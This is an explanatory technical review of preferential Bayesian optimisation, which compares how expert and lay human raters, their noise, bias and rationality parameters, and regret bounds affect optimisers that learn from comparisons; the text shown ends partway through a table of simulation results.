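# Expert and Lay Raters as Guides to a Bayesian Optimiser

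## How an optimiser learns from comparisons, and what makes a rater an expert

Bayesian optimisation finds the best setting of something when every test takes time or money. It builds a probabilistic model of an unknown objective from the tests so far and uses the model to choose what to test next. Engineers tune machine-learning programs with it, and chemists design compounds. The ordinary method needs a measured score from every test, whereas preferential Bayesian optimisation (PBO) works from comparisons. A person picks the best of two or more candidates or ranks them, and the method infers each candidate's utility, a hidden number for how good that person finds it. This suits goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) explains that the alternative in control engineering is to tune a cost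 function by hand until it captures what somebody wants, which is slow and often takes several optimisation runs.

The optimiser uses a person's answers to guide its search, so the choice of person may matter a good deal. Expert raters have training or long experience in the task, which lay raters lack, but they are usually scarcer and more expensive. Whether lay raters can guide the search as well as experts depends on how the method uses their answers and how a study defines "expert".

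### A run with a photograph

*The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) describes an interface for improving the colour of a photo, built as part of an experiment with 60 people. The photo has five settings (brightness, contrast, saturation, temperature and tint), each a number between 0 and 1. Even ten steps per setting would give 100,000 versions, too many for anyone to view. The screen shows four at a time. The person drags a block for each version into one of several regions, labelled from "terrible" to "excellent". Two versions may share a region, and any version the person cannot judge goes into a box marked "I don't know".

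In the first four rounds, the program takes its settings from a quasi-random sequence, which spreads them evenly over the possibilities. The optimiser takes over in round five, and from then on the person may stop whenever the result is good enough. The program ends the run at round twenty, so the person sees at most 80 versions.

Between an answer and the next four versions, the program updates its model of the person's utility and then applies an acquisition function, the rule that picks the next candidates. The model is usually a Gaussian process: a probability distribution over all the utility functions the person might have, under which the utilities of any handful of candidates follow a joint normal distribution. It gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every candidate, including those the person has never seen. A formula called the kernel makes this possible by fixing how closely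 the utilities of two candidates go together. A common choice, for a single setting x, is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is a length that the program fits to the data. Candidates much closer together than ℓ have nearly the same utility, and candidates far apart have unrelated ones. A high rank for one warm, bright version therefore raises the estimate for its neighbours too.

The optimiser uses Bayes' rule to reweight each possible utility function according to how probable the person's answers would be if that function were the true one. When the answers are comparisons, the resulting distribution is not normal, so programs approximate it. BoTorch, the open-source library from Meta that the photo interface ran on, searches for the most probable utilities given all the answers so far and fits a normal distribution around them.

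*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) illustrates the update with an imaginary woman, Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 °C, it is still uncertain under the model whether she prefers 20 °C to 18 °C. After 40, the estimated probability that she does is close to 1, although she has still never compared the two directly.

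For the acquisition function, the photo program extended a rule from *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) called the expected utility of the best option. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, give the general form for q candidates:

E[max{f(x₁), …, f(x_q)}].

Here f is the utility, and the average is over every utility function that the model still allows, weighted by its probability. The program shows the set with the highest value. A set has a high value if it contains a candidate with a high estimated utility, and a higher one if it also contains a candidate uncertain enough that its utility might turn out to be greater. Adding a near-copy of the candidate with the highest estimate contributes almost nothing. Astudillo and colleagues proved that this rule picks the best final question if the rater never errs.

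Not every rule from ordinary Bayesian optimisation works well with comparisons. The popular expected improvement rule steers away from the current favourite once its utility is well known, and it tended to stall in tests by Astudillo and colleagues. Testing the favourite again is of little use when scores are measured directly, but when the optimiser learns from comparisons, putting a newcomer beside the favourite is the main way to find out whether the newcomer is better. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) derived an exact formula, which earlier researchers had thought intractable, for a rule that looks one answer ahead. This rule often beat existing ones on benchmark problems.

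After the last question, the optimiser usually recommends the candidate with the highest expected utility. In the photo run, the person decides when to stop, so the result depends on their patience and standards as well as their eye for colour.

### From a utility to an answer

To apply Bayes' rule the program needs the probability of an answer, given the utilities. The older of the two usual formulas goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. The person perceives the utility of each candidate with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and picks whichever candidate seems better at that moment. The difference between two such errors has variance 2σ², which gives

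P(A over B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, rising from 0 to 1 and passing through one half at zero. In words, σ is the amount of noise in the person's sense of how good a candidate is. If A is better by one unit and σ is 1, the person picks A about 76% of the time. With σ at 2 the figure falls to 64%, and with σ at one half it rises to 92%. When two candidates are equally good, everyone is at 50%.

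A differently shaped error, the Gumbel distribution, leads to the logistic formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(f(A) − f(B)))).

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, the answers are random. When the options differ by one unit, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. The two curves are nearly the same if β is about 1.2/σ, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. For a pick among several candidates, Astudillo and colleagues use a version in which the probability of choosing candidate i is proportional to exp(f(xᵢ)/λ), where the noise level λ is 1/β. Beyond photos, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies Thurstone's formula to training AI systems on human comparisons.

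Astudillo and colleagues estimate the noise level from the answers, along with the rest of the model. Many systems instead use one fixed value for all raters. BoTorch's code sets σ to 1 in its Thurstone version and β to 1 in its logistic version, and Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues (2025) also fix σ in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. Fixing the noise is mathematically sound because doubling both the noise and every utility gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the two cannot be estimated separately from comparisons alone. BoTorch therefore keeps the noise fixed and fits the overall scale of the utility function.

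Assuming a constant noise level σ does little harm in principle when there is only one rater, because an erratic person ends up with a flat utility function, which has the same effect as a high σ. It becomes a problem when answers from several people go into one model, because an expert's answer and a lay rater's then carry the same weight, however reliable each is. The same σ also applies to every question in the run, whether easy or hard, early or late. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that constant noise is an assumption, and that a model from 2024 already relaxes it.

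### Formats for the answer

Siivola, Dhaka and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preferential Batch Bayesian Optimization* that scoring a film from zero to ten requires a sense of the scale, which a viewer gets only by seeing many films. Anyone, however, can say which of two films they liked more. Since a settled scale is part of what raters gain from experience, there is reason to hope that comparisons will narrow the gap between lay and expert raters.

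A pairwise question offers two candidates and yields one preference, while a listwise question offers more candidates and yields several preferences. Picking a winner out of four settles three pairs, and ranking all four settles six. Ranking takes more work, however, and the extra information may not justify the effort. In simulations by Siivola and colleagues, the gain from a full ranking over picking only a winner was smaller than the difference between one acquisition function and another.

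Researchers disagree about how much it helps to give raters longer lists. Siivola and colleagues saw no clear difference between lists of two and lists of up to six, while Astudillo and colleagues got markedly faster progress with four candidates than with two. Part of the disagreement may arise because Siivola's team plotted progress against the number of candidates evaluated and Astudillo's team plotted it against the number of questions. A question with four candidates uses twice as many candidates as a question with two. The right measure depends on whether it is harder to produce candidates or to get the rater's attention.

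In *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020) let the person use a slider to move along one line through the space of candidates and stop at the best point. In their example, the person rotates a molecule above a surface to the angle at which they think it would most probably bind. Choosing that angle means preferring it to every other angle on the line, so one answer is equivalent to an unlimited number of pairwise comparisons along it. This helps when there are many settings, because the number of possible pairs grows very quickly and the program learns very little from each one. However, using the slider takes effort, and Mikkola and colleagues warn that useful feedback becomes harder to give as the slider changes more settings at once.

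Other formats make a similar trade by asking people to correct a proposed solution or sort candidates into ordered categories, such as poor to excellent. Both ask more of the person but speed up learning under suitable assumptions about the noise, according to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026). The photo interface is a hybrid because its labelled regions record both the ranking of the versions and the distances between them. After testing six interfaces with 360 people, Ou, Mayer and colleagues recommend this kind of ranking with distances in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026).

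### Completeness and transitivity

A single utility function can describe a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two candidates, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For a finite set of candidates, these conditions guarantee that a utility function exists, but people violate both.

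Transitivity can fail when a rater notices something new partway through the comparisons. Suppose someone prefers photo A to B and B to C because of the brightness. Comparing A with C, they notice for the first time that A turns the faces orange, and they choose C. No assignment of numbers to the three photos can reproduce all three choices. Differences too small to perceive cause a milder failure. Alice might be unable to tell 19 degrees from 19.3, or 19.3 from 19.6, but still notice the difference between 19 and 19.6.

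Completeness fails when a person has several aims and no settled way to trade them off. Benavoli and Azzimonti imagine that Alice wants one temperature for exercise and another for relaxing. Asked which of two temperatures she prefers, she may have no answer. This differs from indifference, because a slight improvement to one option would decide the matter if she were indifferent, but may well not decide it when her aims conflict. A model needs several utility functions to represent such a person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows mathematically that a model with only one utility function assumes complete preferences.

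Ou and colleagues' 2022 interface paper listed nine optimisers, of which one could represent indifference and none could represent an incomplete preference. Erarslan and colleagues have since added an "equal" answer to Thurstone's model. The person gives this answer whenever the perceived gap between two options is below a threshold, which the program learns from the answers. Their example of a hard choice is an avocado toast with better spices but less crunch, and their model represents that conflict, like indifference, as a small difference in utility.

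Interfaces differ in how they handle a rater who cannot decide. If the rater is forced to choose, the answer is arbitrary, and Mikkola and colleagues argue that the model should then remain uncertain in that region. In the study with 360 people, Ou and colleagues offered an "I don't know" option but discarded those answers and the ties, because their optimiser could not represent them and a made-up order would have added noise. Such an optimiser therefore gets less data per round from a rater who is often undecided.

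PBO also assumes that the utility stays fixed during the run. Someone who works out what they like while rating will contradict their early answers. The usual models treat every reversal as noise, whether it came from carelessness or a change of mind.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies settle this question in at least four ways, and the people they end up calling experts can be quite different.

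The easiest way to identify expert raters is to ask people how skilled they are. In their 360-person study, Ou and colleagues asked the 180 people who worked on photos to describe their own skill at colour enhancement. Nearly 59% said none or novice, and one person said expert. Anyone who recruits raters from an online panel, as this study did, should expect very few specialists.

Years of work are easier to check, but they measure exposure more than skill. A pre-test measures skill directly, provided that somebody knows the right answers. *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) used such a test with students, who briefly saw a plot of a mathematical function and then judged, for pairs of points, where the function was higher. It defined a student's expertise as the share of correct answers. This definition is very clear, but knowledge from a brief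 look at a plot is very different from expertise built over a career.

The fourth way to define an expert is by rank within the sample. For the experiment with 60 people, Ou and colleagues combined self-described skill, length of work experience and how recent that experience was, and split the participants in each task into three groups of nearly equal size. This method always produces a top group, even if its members have modest skills. In the photo task, one participant in twenty claimed to be experienced and nobody claimed to be an expert, yet the "experienced" group had six members. The 2023 paper states that its labels are relative. Comparing such groups shows how people with somewhat more practice differ from people with somewhat less, but it provides little evidence about professionals.

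Skill with the tool is a separate kind of expertise, which an outstanding photographer can lack. *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization* (2020) divides users by whether they already knew about Bayesian optimisation, and suggests that those who did may have reached similar final scores in fewer rounds.

All of these definitions assume that some answers are better than others, which is doubtful for some uses of PBO. In one application that Astudillo and colleagues describe, a person walks briefly in a powered exoskeleton under two gait settings and says which was more comfortable, a judgement no engineer can overrule. When the aim is to please a particular user, as it also is with room temperature, toast and holiday photos, that user's utility is the target, and an expert rater can at best make an informed guess about it. By contrast, physics determines how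 the molecule binds to the surface, and the rater's utility is useful only so far as it matches the physics. Many tasks fall in between. A news summary, for example, has to preserve the meaning of the article, which a careful reader can check, but its wording is partly a matter of taste.

### Noise, consistency, agreement, accuracy and bias

Studies that compare lay and expert raters often measure different things under similar names. Noise is random error that makes a person answer the same question differently at different times. Consistency is how often a person repeats the same answer, and it falls as noise rises. A consistent rater can still be wrong. If errors are independent, a rater who picks the better option nine times in ten and one who picks the worse option nine times in ten will both give the same answer twice on 82% of pairs.

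Accuracy is the share of answers that match a right answer known by other means, so it can be measured only where such an answer exists. Agreement is how often different people answer alike. Researchers often use it when they have no right answer to compare with, but people can agree because they are all correct or because they all make the same mistake. A shared bias is an error that many raters in a group make in the same direction. For example, the red of a coat in a catalogue photo has to match the fabric. If most lay raters like strong colours, they will tend to choose too much saturation. They may do so consistently and in close agreement, and averaging the answers of a hundred raters will make the estimate more precise without correcting the red. The same answers would be a matter of taste in a holiday photo, where the colours don't have to match anything.

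Neither choice formula has a term for bias. Both assume that errors are random in direction, so a rater's consistent bias towards saturated colours becomes part of the estimated utility, and the optimiser favours saturated colours too. Even a random error can act like a bias if it stays the same whenever a candidate is compared. Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this with 80 comparisons of temperatures in which every temperature had its own fixed disturbance, such as a draught in the house. A model that treated the error in each answer as independent included the disturbances in its estimate of Alice's utility, and the uncertainty it gave for that estimate was far too small.

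An estimate of β from the answers alone measures how well those answers fit one smooth utility function. A confident rater with a steady bias can therefore get a high β, while a rater who is accurate on average but keeps changing the criterion will get a low one.

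## Theory: what a noisy or biased answer is worth

A rater can pick the worse of two options by chance or because of a shared bias, and a single wrong answer looks the same either way. Random errors cancel out over many answers, and simple arithmetic can estimate how many extra questions this takes, but a shared bias remains however many answers are collected.

### The value of one answer

Under Thurstone's formula, raters with noise σ of 0.5, 1 and 2 pick the better of two options one unit apart 92%, 76% and 64% of the time, respectively. The formula underlies new methods such as those in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

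These percentages understate how far apart the raters are, because even a coin toss is right half the time. Information theory offers a better measure, the bit. If either order of the two options is equally likely beforehand, an answer that is right with probability p is worth 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A rater who never errs supplies 1 bit of information per answer, and one who answers at random supplies none. The three raters above supply about 0.60, 0.21 and 0.06 bits, so one answer from the least noisy rater carries about as much information as eleven from the noisiest.

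That ratio depends on the gap between the options. If they differ by four units, even the noisiest rater is right 92% of the time, and one answer from the steadiest rater is worth less than two from the noisiest. As the gap shrinks towards zero, the ratio rises towards sixteen, the square of the ratio between the two raters' noise levels. An optimiser usually begins with candidates that differ widely and ends with candidates that are nearly equal, so if experts are less noisy than lay raters, their advantage should be greatest late in the run.

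An expert who is right on 90% of pairs provides 0.53 bits per answer, and a lay rater who is right on 70% provides 0.12. The expert is therefore worth between four and five lay raters if the program pools answers ideally, by spreading the questions over many different pairs and combining the answers through a model. Putting the same pair to everyone is less efficient, because later answers mostly repeat what earlier ones have settled. On a single pair, it takes seven lay raters to supply as much information as the expert, provided the program records the tally, since a 7–0 vote is much stronger evidence than a 4–3 vote. If it records only the majority's choice, it takes nine lay raters to reach 90% accuracy.

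A Gaussian process treats every answer as a separate observation and uses it to update its estimates for neighbouring candidates, so it should need fewer lay answers than a simple vote. Even with simple voting, lay raters would be cheaper if each charged less than a ninth of the expert's fee. Both claims assume that the lay raters' errors are independent and that each rater is right more than half the time on every pair.

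### Where voting stops working

Suppose that on one pair in five the lay raters share a bias and pick the wrong option 70% of the time. On the other pairs they are right 70% of the time, as before. A single lay rater is now right on 62% of all pairs. Nine votes raise this to about 74% and twenty-five votes to 79%, but no number of votes raises it above 80%, so an expert who is right 81% of the time will beat a lay panel of any size. On the biased pairs, voting lowers accuracy from 30% for one lay rater to 10% for a panel of nine and 2% for a panel of twenty-five.

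A moderate bias can make lay raters get about a fifth of the pairs wrong. Suppose the catalogue photo of the red coat matches the fabric best at a saturation s of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the true utility is −(s − 0.5)². If lay raters add 0.2s because they like strong colours, their utility peaks at 0.6. Even with no noise, they then get a pair wrong whenever the midpoint of its two settings lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which happens for 18% of pairs drawn at random.

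The proportion of biased pairs in a random sample can be a poor guide to the damage, because an optimiser does not draw pairs at random. It follows the answers towards 0.6, and once both candidates lie between 0.5 and 0.6, every answer is wrong. A bias that affects only comparisons between bad candidates, such as two badly overexposed photos, does very little harm because the optimiser soon stops selecting them.

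The same example gives a rough idea of when to stop collecting lay answers. The random error in an estimated setting shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, while the bias stays at 0.1. If the random error is 0.5 after one answer, it falls to 0.1 after twenty-five, and further answers help little. With a small budget, a steady rater with a slight bias may well give a better result than an erratic rater with none.

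### Mistakes that reveal the size of a gap

So far, noisier raters have been worse raters. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found an exception while studying how AI systems can learn their objectives from human comparisons. If A is slightly better than B, a perfectly rational rater picks A every time, which shows the order but not the size of the gap. A noisier rater sometimes picks B, which shows that the gap is small.

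The table below uses the logistic formula to show how strong this effect is for a pair whose utilities differ by one unit. It assumes that the program has the correct value of each rater's rationality parameter β.

| β | Right answers | Information about the order, per answer | Typical error in the estimated gap after 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.08 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.05 |
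| 5 | 99% | 0.94 bits | 0.08 |

The most rational rater is by far the best for learning the order, but the rater in the middle is the best for learning the size of the gap. The most rational rater is no better for that purpose than the one who is wrong 30% of the time. A rater with β at 10 would make about one mistake in 22,000 answers, so the program would learn only that the gap is large.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on simulated restaurant-goers. The program learned three weights, for cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness, from 100 comparisons of randomly generated restaurants. It could put each question to any of 21 simulated raters, whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Choosing the rater whose answer should most reduce the expected error worked better than always asking the most rational one. The program tended to select highly rational raters at first, while it was still learning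 whether each weight was positive or negative, and less rational ones later, when it was refining the sizes of the weights.

This result is weaker support for lay raters in PBO than it may seem. The main error measure was the distance between the estimated and true weights, which includes error in their overall scale. Doubling all three weights doesn't change the restaurants' ranking, so an optimiser that only has to recommend the best one doesn't need the scale. A perfectly rational rater's answers can never reveal the scale, which probably explains some of the noisier raters' advantage. The questions also stayed random throughout, whereas in PBO the candidates grow more alike, so a given rater makes more mistakes as the run goes on. The β that reveals most about a gap is about 2.4 divided by the size of the gap, or 24 for a gap of 0.1. Late in a run, the more rational rater is therefore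 likely to be the better source for both the order of the candidates and the size of the gaps between them.

Barnett and colleagues also proved that the program's beliefs converge on the true weights as the number of random questions grows without limit, even when some raters are noisier than others. The proof compares the true weights with any rival set. On average, each answer favours the true weights by an amount that depends on how much the two sets' predictions differ. This amount is positive whenever β is positive and finite, so the evidence against the rival accumulates without limit. A rater with β at zero contributes nothing, and an infinitely rational rater's answers cannot separate two sets of weights that order every pair in the same way.

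The theorem requires each β to be known and constant. All raters must have the same true weights, their errors must follow the logistic formula (the "Boltzmann-rational" model), and the program must assign the true weights a nonzero probability at the start.

Real lay raters probably meet some of these conditions. Anyone who gets most questions right and a few wrong has a positive, finite β on average. But nobody knows a new rater's β in advance, and comparisons alone cannot separate it from the size of the utility gaps. A rater who errs on one pair in ten could be steady and facing small gaps, or erratic and facing large ones. Unless the program can distinguish these cases, it cannot infer the size of a gap from the error rate.

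The requirement about errors is harder to meet. Under the logistic formula, a rater never picks the worse option more than half the time, so no positive β can describe the lay raters who were wrong 70% of the time on a fifth of the pairs. Given such answers, the program converges on the weights that best predict them, which may not be the true ones. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic bias, and their raters were all simulated, so their experiment could not show whether real people satisfy the conditions.

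### Setting β wrongly

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examined what happens when a program assumes the wrong β. Simulated people taught a robot which coloured squares on a grid to prefer by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes or stopping the robot partway. One version of the program assumed that β was 1. Another estimated β in a calibration phase, from people's answers to questions about goals it had already been given. With twenty calibration answers, five for each of four goals, the second version did about as well as a program that had been given the true β.

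Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a program is told that two options differ by one unit, but not which is better. The rater's true β is 1, so they are right 73% of the time, and each answer should multiply the odds on the option they pick by 2.7. If the program assumes a β of 5, it multiplies them by about 148. After three answers, there is an 18% chance that most were wrong, in which case the program gives odds of at least 148 to 1 in favour of the wrong order. If the true β is 5 and the program assumes 1, three right answers produce odds of only 20 to 1 in favour of the right order, which is too cautious.

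Ghosal and colleagues proved general versions of both parts of this. When a person makes a mistaken choice, the probability the model gives that choice under the true goal falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true goal remains among the best-fitting goals whatever β the model assumes. They recommend guessing a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

Treating every answer as certain is the extreme form of overestimation. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared its optimiser with a method that considers only utility functions consistent with all the answers so far. When the simulated answers contained random errors, that method got stuck on candidates that were better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

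In a mixed group, a single β will be too high for the noisy raters and too low for the steady ones. Suppose two lay raters, each right 70% of the time, disagree with an expert who is right 90% of the time. The expert's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 and the two lay answers together give 5.4 to 1, so the expert is more likely to be right. A program that uses the same β for all three will favour the lay raters' answer, although it should take three lay raters to outweigh the expert.

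Estimating β can also compensate for some kinds of bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the most intense moment of a route, or who were too optimistic about where a move would take them. Estimating β from their demonstrations improved the results for the first two groups but not for the optimists. Even where it helped, a program with an exact model of the bias often did much better. When short-sightedness was strong, many goals explained the behaviour about equally well, and when optimism was strong, no goal explained it. Lowering β makes a program less confident in biased answers but doesn't correct for the direction of the bias.

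The level of noise also affects which format works best. When the simulated people were very noisy, comparisons gave the program more information than demonstrations did, even with the same β for both. A noisy demonstrator may take any of many uninformative routes, while a comparison limits the person to two options that the program has chosen. When the simulated people were highly rational, demonstrations were more informative. This modestly favours using PBO with lay raters, since its questions suit people whose answers are noisy.

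Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five goals. The demonstrations were hard by design, because the robot slipped, and estimating β helped with them. The comparisons were easy, and people answered them almost perfectly, so estimating β made little difference. The study therefore offers some evidence that ordinary people can be very reliable when the goal is explicit and the options are easy to tell apart. It is much weaker evidence about judging the colour of a photo or the binding of a molecule, where experts might have an advantage.

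### What regret bounds say about noise

Mathematicians usually judge an optimiser by its regret, which is how much worse the candidates it showed were than the best one, summed over all the questions in a run. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of questions T, the average per question falls towards zero, so the optimiser must increasingly be showing candidates nearly as good as the best. A regret bound is a proof that the total cannot grow faster than a given rate, except with some small probability.

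Xu and colleagues proved the first such bound for PBO over a continuous range of settings. For smooth utility functions, total regret grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. Average regret falls in proportion to one over the fourth root of T, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many questions. A year later, in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) lowered the growth in total regret to roughly the square root of T, so halving the average takes only four times as many questions. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation has the same rate, so the number of questions need not grow faster with noisy comparisons than with noisy scores, although the constants may differ a good deal.

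Many of these bounds depend on the slope of the link function, the curve that turns a utility gap into a probability. The curve is steepest when two options are nearly equal, so a small change in the gap noticeably changes how often the rater picks each. When one option is far better, the curve is almost flat, and the rater would pick that option nearly every time even if the gap were somewhat larger or smaller. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call this saturation. A program can badly misestimate such a gap and still predict the answers almost perfectly, so the answers do little to correct the estimate.

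The usual measure of the problem is κ, the largest value of one divided by the slope. One divided by the slope is 4 when the two options are equal. If utilities range from −5 to 5, the largest gap is 10 and κ exceeds 22,000. Kayal and colleagues set out to improve an earlier bound that grew with the square of κ, which is nearly half a billion in this case.

In each round, their method queries the pairs whose order is most uncertain, then discards every candidate unlikely to be the best. Later questions therefore compare nearly equal candidates, where the curve is steep, and κ no longer appears in the long-run bound. κ still matters in the first round, and the guarantee applies only to runs above a minimum length. Zhang and colleagues get a similar improvement for a wider class of models by pairing the current favourite with a promising but uncertain rival. The number of questions with large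 errors can still be exponential in the range of utilities, but it grows only with the logarithm of T.

Some recent methods accept a dependence on κ in order to be simpler. Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, analyse a program that draws two utility functions at random from its current posterior and shows the rater the best candidate under each. Its regret grows no faster than it would with measured scores. But the program's margin of error contains the square root of κ, so raising κ from 4 to 22,000 makes the main part of that margin about 74 times wider, other things being equal.

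In these papers, the unit of utility includes the noise level, so a noisy rater has a narrow range of utilities and a κ close to 4. The link function is therefore steep across that range, which helps learning. The disadvantage of noise appears when the guarantee is translated back into how good the result is. Kayal and colleagues measure regret by how often the rater would prefer the best candidate to the one shown. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows that regret measured in probabilities is at most a quarter of the regret measured in utility, and at least that utility regret multiplied by the link function's smallest slope.

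Suppose an optimiser guarantees that the rater would prefer the true best candidate to the recommended one at most 55% of the time. If the rater's β is 5, the recommended candidate is at most 0.04 units worse than the best. If β is 0.5, it may be 0.4 units worse, because such a rater would barely notice the difference. For smooth utilities, the number of questions in Kayal and colleagues' result grows as the inverse square of the permitted error in probability. Getting within 0.04 units with the noisier rater would therefore take about a hundred times as many questions. In general, doubling the noise quadruples the number of questions needed, just as it quarters the bits in an answer when two options are close.

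These rates describe long runs and omit constant factors, so they can't predict what will happen in twenty rounds with a photo. For noisy answers, Astudillo and colleagues could prove only that their rule comes within a fixed amount of the best possible choice when looking one question ahead.

All the regret bounds assume that the program is given the link function and that the rater's answers are random draws from it. Tests of the methods often rely on the same assumption. Xu and colleagues drew their answers from the link function. In a test on 63 catalysts made of silver, gold and zinc, Lazzaro and colleagues generated the comparisons from recorded hydrogen yields, without asking any chemists to compare the catalysts.

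Every theorem defines the "best candidate" as the one with the highest utility for the rater. If a lay rater prefers the coat at a saturation of 0.6, their answers satisfy all the assumptions and the optimiser converges on 0.6. Its regret is then zero as the theorem measures it, but regret measured by the customer's utility keeps growing with every question.

Some theorists consider wrong answers that are not random. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) assumes that an adversary can reverse up to C answers in total during a run. An adversary would need to reverse only about eight answers in every hundred to imitate the lay raters with the bias on a fifth of the pairs. But a fixed number of reversals matters less as a run gets longer, while a shared bias keeps producing wrong answers for as long as the questions continue, so protection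 against a limited number of reversals is of little use against it.

The size of the bias limits the harm. If a rater's utility never differs from the true one by more than e, the candidate the rater likes best is at most 2e worse than the true best. In the worst case, the rater undervalues the best candidate by e and overvalues their own favourite by e. For the coat, e is 0.1 once a constant that affects no comparison is removed, so the loss could be as much as 0.2. The actual loss is only 0.01, because the true utility is nearly flat around its peak. A lay rater's bias may therefore do little harm when the utility is this flat, but finding e requires measuring the true goal, for example by comparing the photo with the fabric.

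## Simulations: artificial raters of known accuracy

Simulations make it easy to measure the harm done by a noisy or biased rater, because the researchers choose a mathematical function whose best point they know. The Branin function, for example, has two settings and three equally good best points. A program takes the place of the human rater. For each comparison, it looks up the function's value at both candidates and then answers correctly or incorrectly according to rules the researchers have set. The researchers repeat the run dozens of times from different starting points and average the regret. In most of these studies, regret means the gap between the best possible value and the value of the optimiser's final choice, not a total over the whole run.

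A simulation can keep the function, the optimiser and the budget the same for every rater, so any difference in the results comes from the raters' answers or from chance. No experiment with people offers this much control. However, the researchers also decide how the simulated raters make mistakes, and that decision can largely determine the result.

The crudest simulated rater gives a wrong answer to a fixed share of questions, however easy they are. The main simulations in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* used a constant error rate of 10%. A further test used Thurstone's formula, with enough noise to produce a 10% error rate when both candidates came from the best tenth. Under this formula, a rater makes fewer mistakes on easy pairs, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a description of the pairs. Researchers can also have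 the rater answer every question from the same distorted copy of the function, so that it repeats its mistakes as a biased person would.

### Random errors

In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019), a program learned about air-taxi flights from simulated comparisons, some of which were wrong at random. After about 40 questions, its estimate was close to the true value when 20% of the answers were wrong, but not when 30% were. An answer with a 30% chance of error carries less than half as much information as one with a 20% chance, so the program may have failed partly because it needed more questions. The researchers considered this a harsh test because real experts are more likely to make mistakes when two options are similar than when they are very different.

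Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) got useful guidance from a less accurate rater in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*. Their optimiser chooses five settings of a laser pulse that compresses fusion fuel, then receives the measured energy yield after each shot. Before the first shot, a rater compares pairs of candidates, and the program trains a model of the rater's preferences on these comparisons. They also tested the method on molecules, superconductors and the tuning of three machine-learning programs.

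Luna Gutierrez and colleagues simulated raters who were right on 50%, 75% or 100% of pairs, where 50% amounts to guessing. On most tasks, the raters at 75% and 100% both led to better results than guessing did, and the researchers conclude that even 75% accuracy usually brings significant benefits. They present the results as curves without quantifying the gap between 75% and 100%, so the study does not establish that the two are equivalent. A hundred answers at 75% accuracy carry only about as much information as nineteen perfect ones. The less accurate raters may still have helped because the optimiser needed only rough guidance about where to start.

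It could manage with rough guidance because the measurements gradually take over. The program's estimate for each candidate is a weighted average of what the preference model and the measurements predict. The weight on the rater's preferences is

w = 1 / (1 + r + 0.1t²),

where t is the number of the current step and r is the preference model's variance divided by that of the model trained on measurements. If the two models are equally uncertain, the rater's weight falls from 48% at the first shot to 8% at the tenth. In the long run, even a hostile rater does no lasting harm. But a fusion laboratory gets at most about ten shots a day, on a few days a year, and a bad rater could waste several of them.

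In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026), the program determines how much to rely on the rater. Each measurement uses five units of a 150-unit budget, and each comparison uses one. Before choosing either, the program estimates how much the result would improve its final recommendation and divides that by the number of units required. For comparisons, this calculation extends Wu and Gardner's exact formula. Measurements and comparisons update the same Gaussian process.

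On Hartmann, a test function with six settings, this method reached 98.4% of the best possible value on average. A version limited to measurements reached 92.9%, and one limited to comparisons reached 87.4%. On Branin, which has only two settings and so less space to search, the full method did no better than measurements alone.

Haltia and colleagues then made the rater noisier. The table shows the share of the optimiser's budget that went to comparisons at the start and end of the run on the Hartmann function. The accuracy figures are estimates from the formula 1 − arctan(σ)/π, which assumes that the function's values are normally distributed.

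| Noise σ | Approximate accuracy on random pairs | Spending on comparisons, first quarter of budget | Spending on comparisons, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 95% | 4% |
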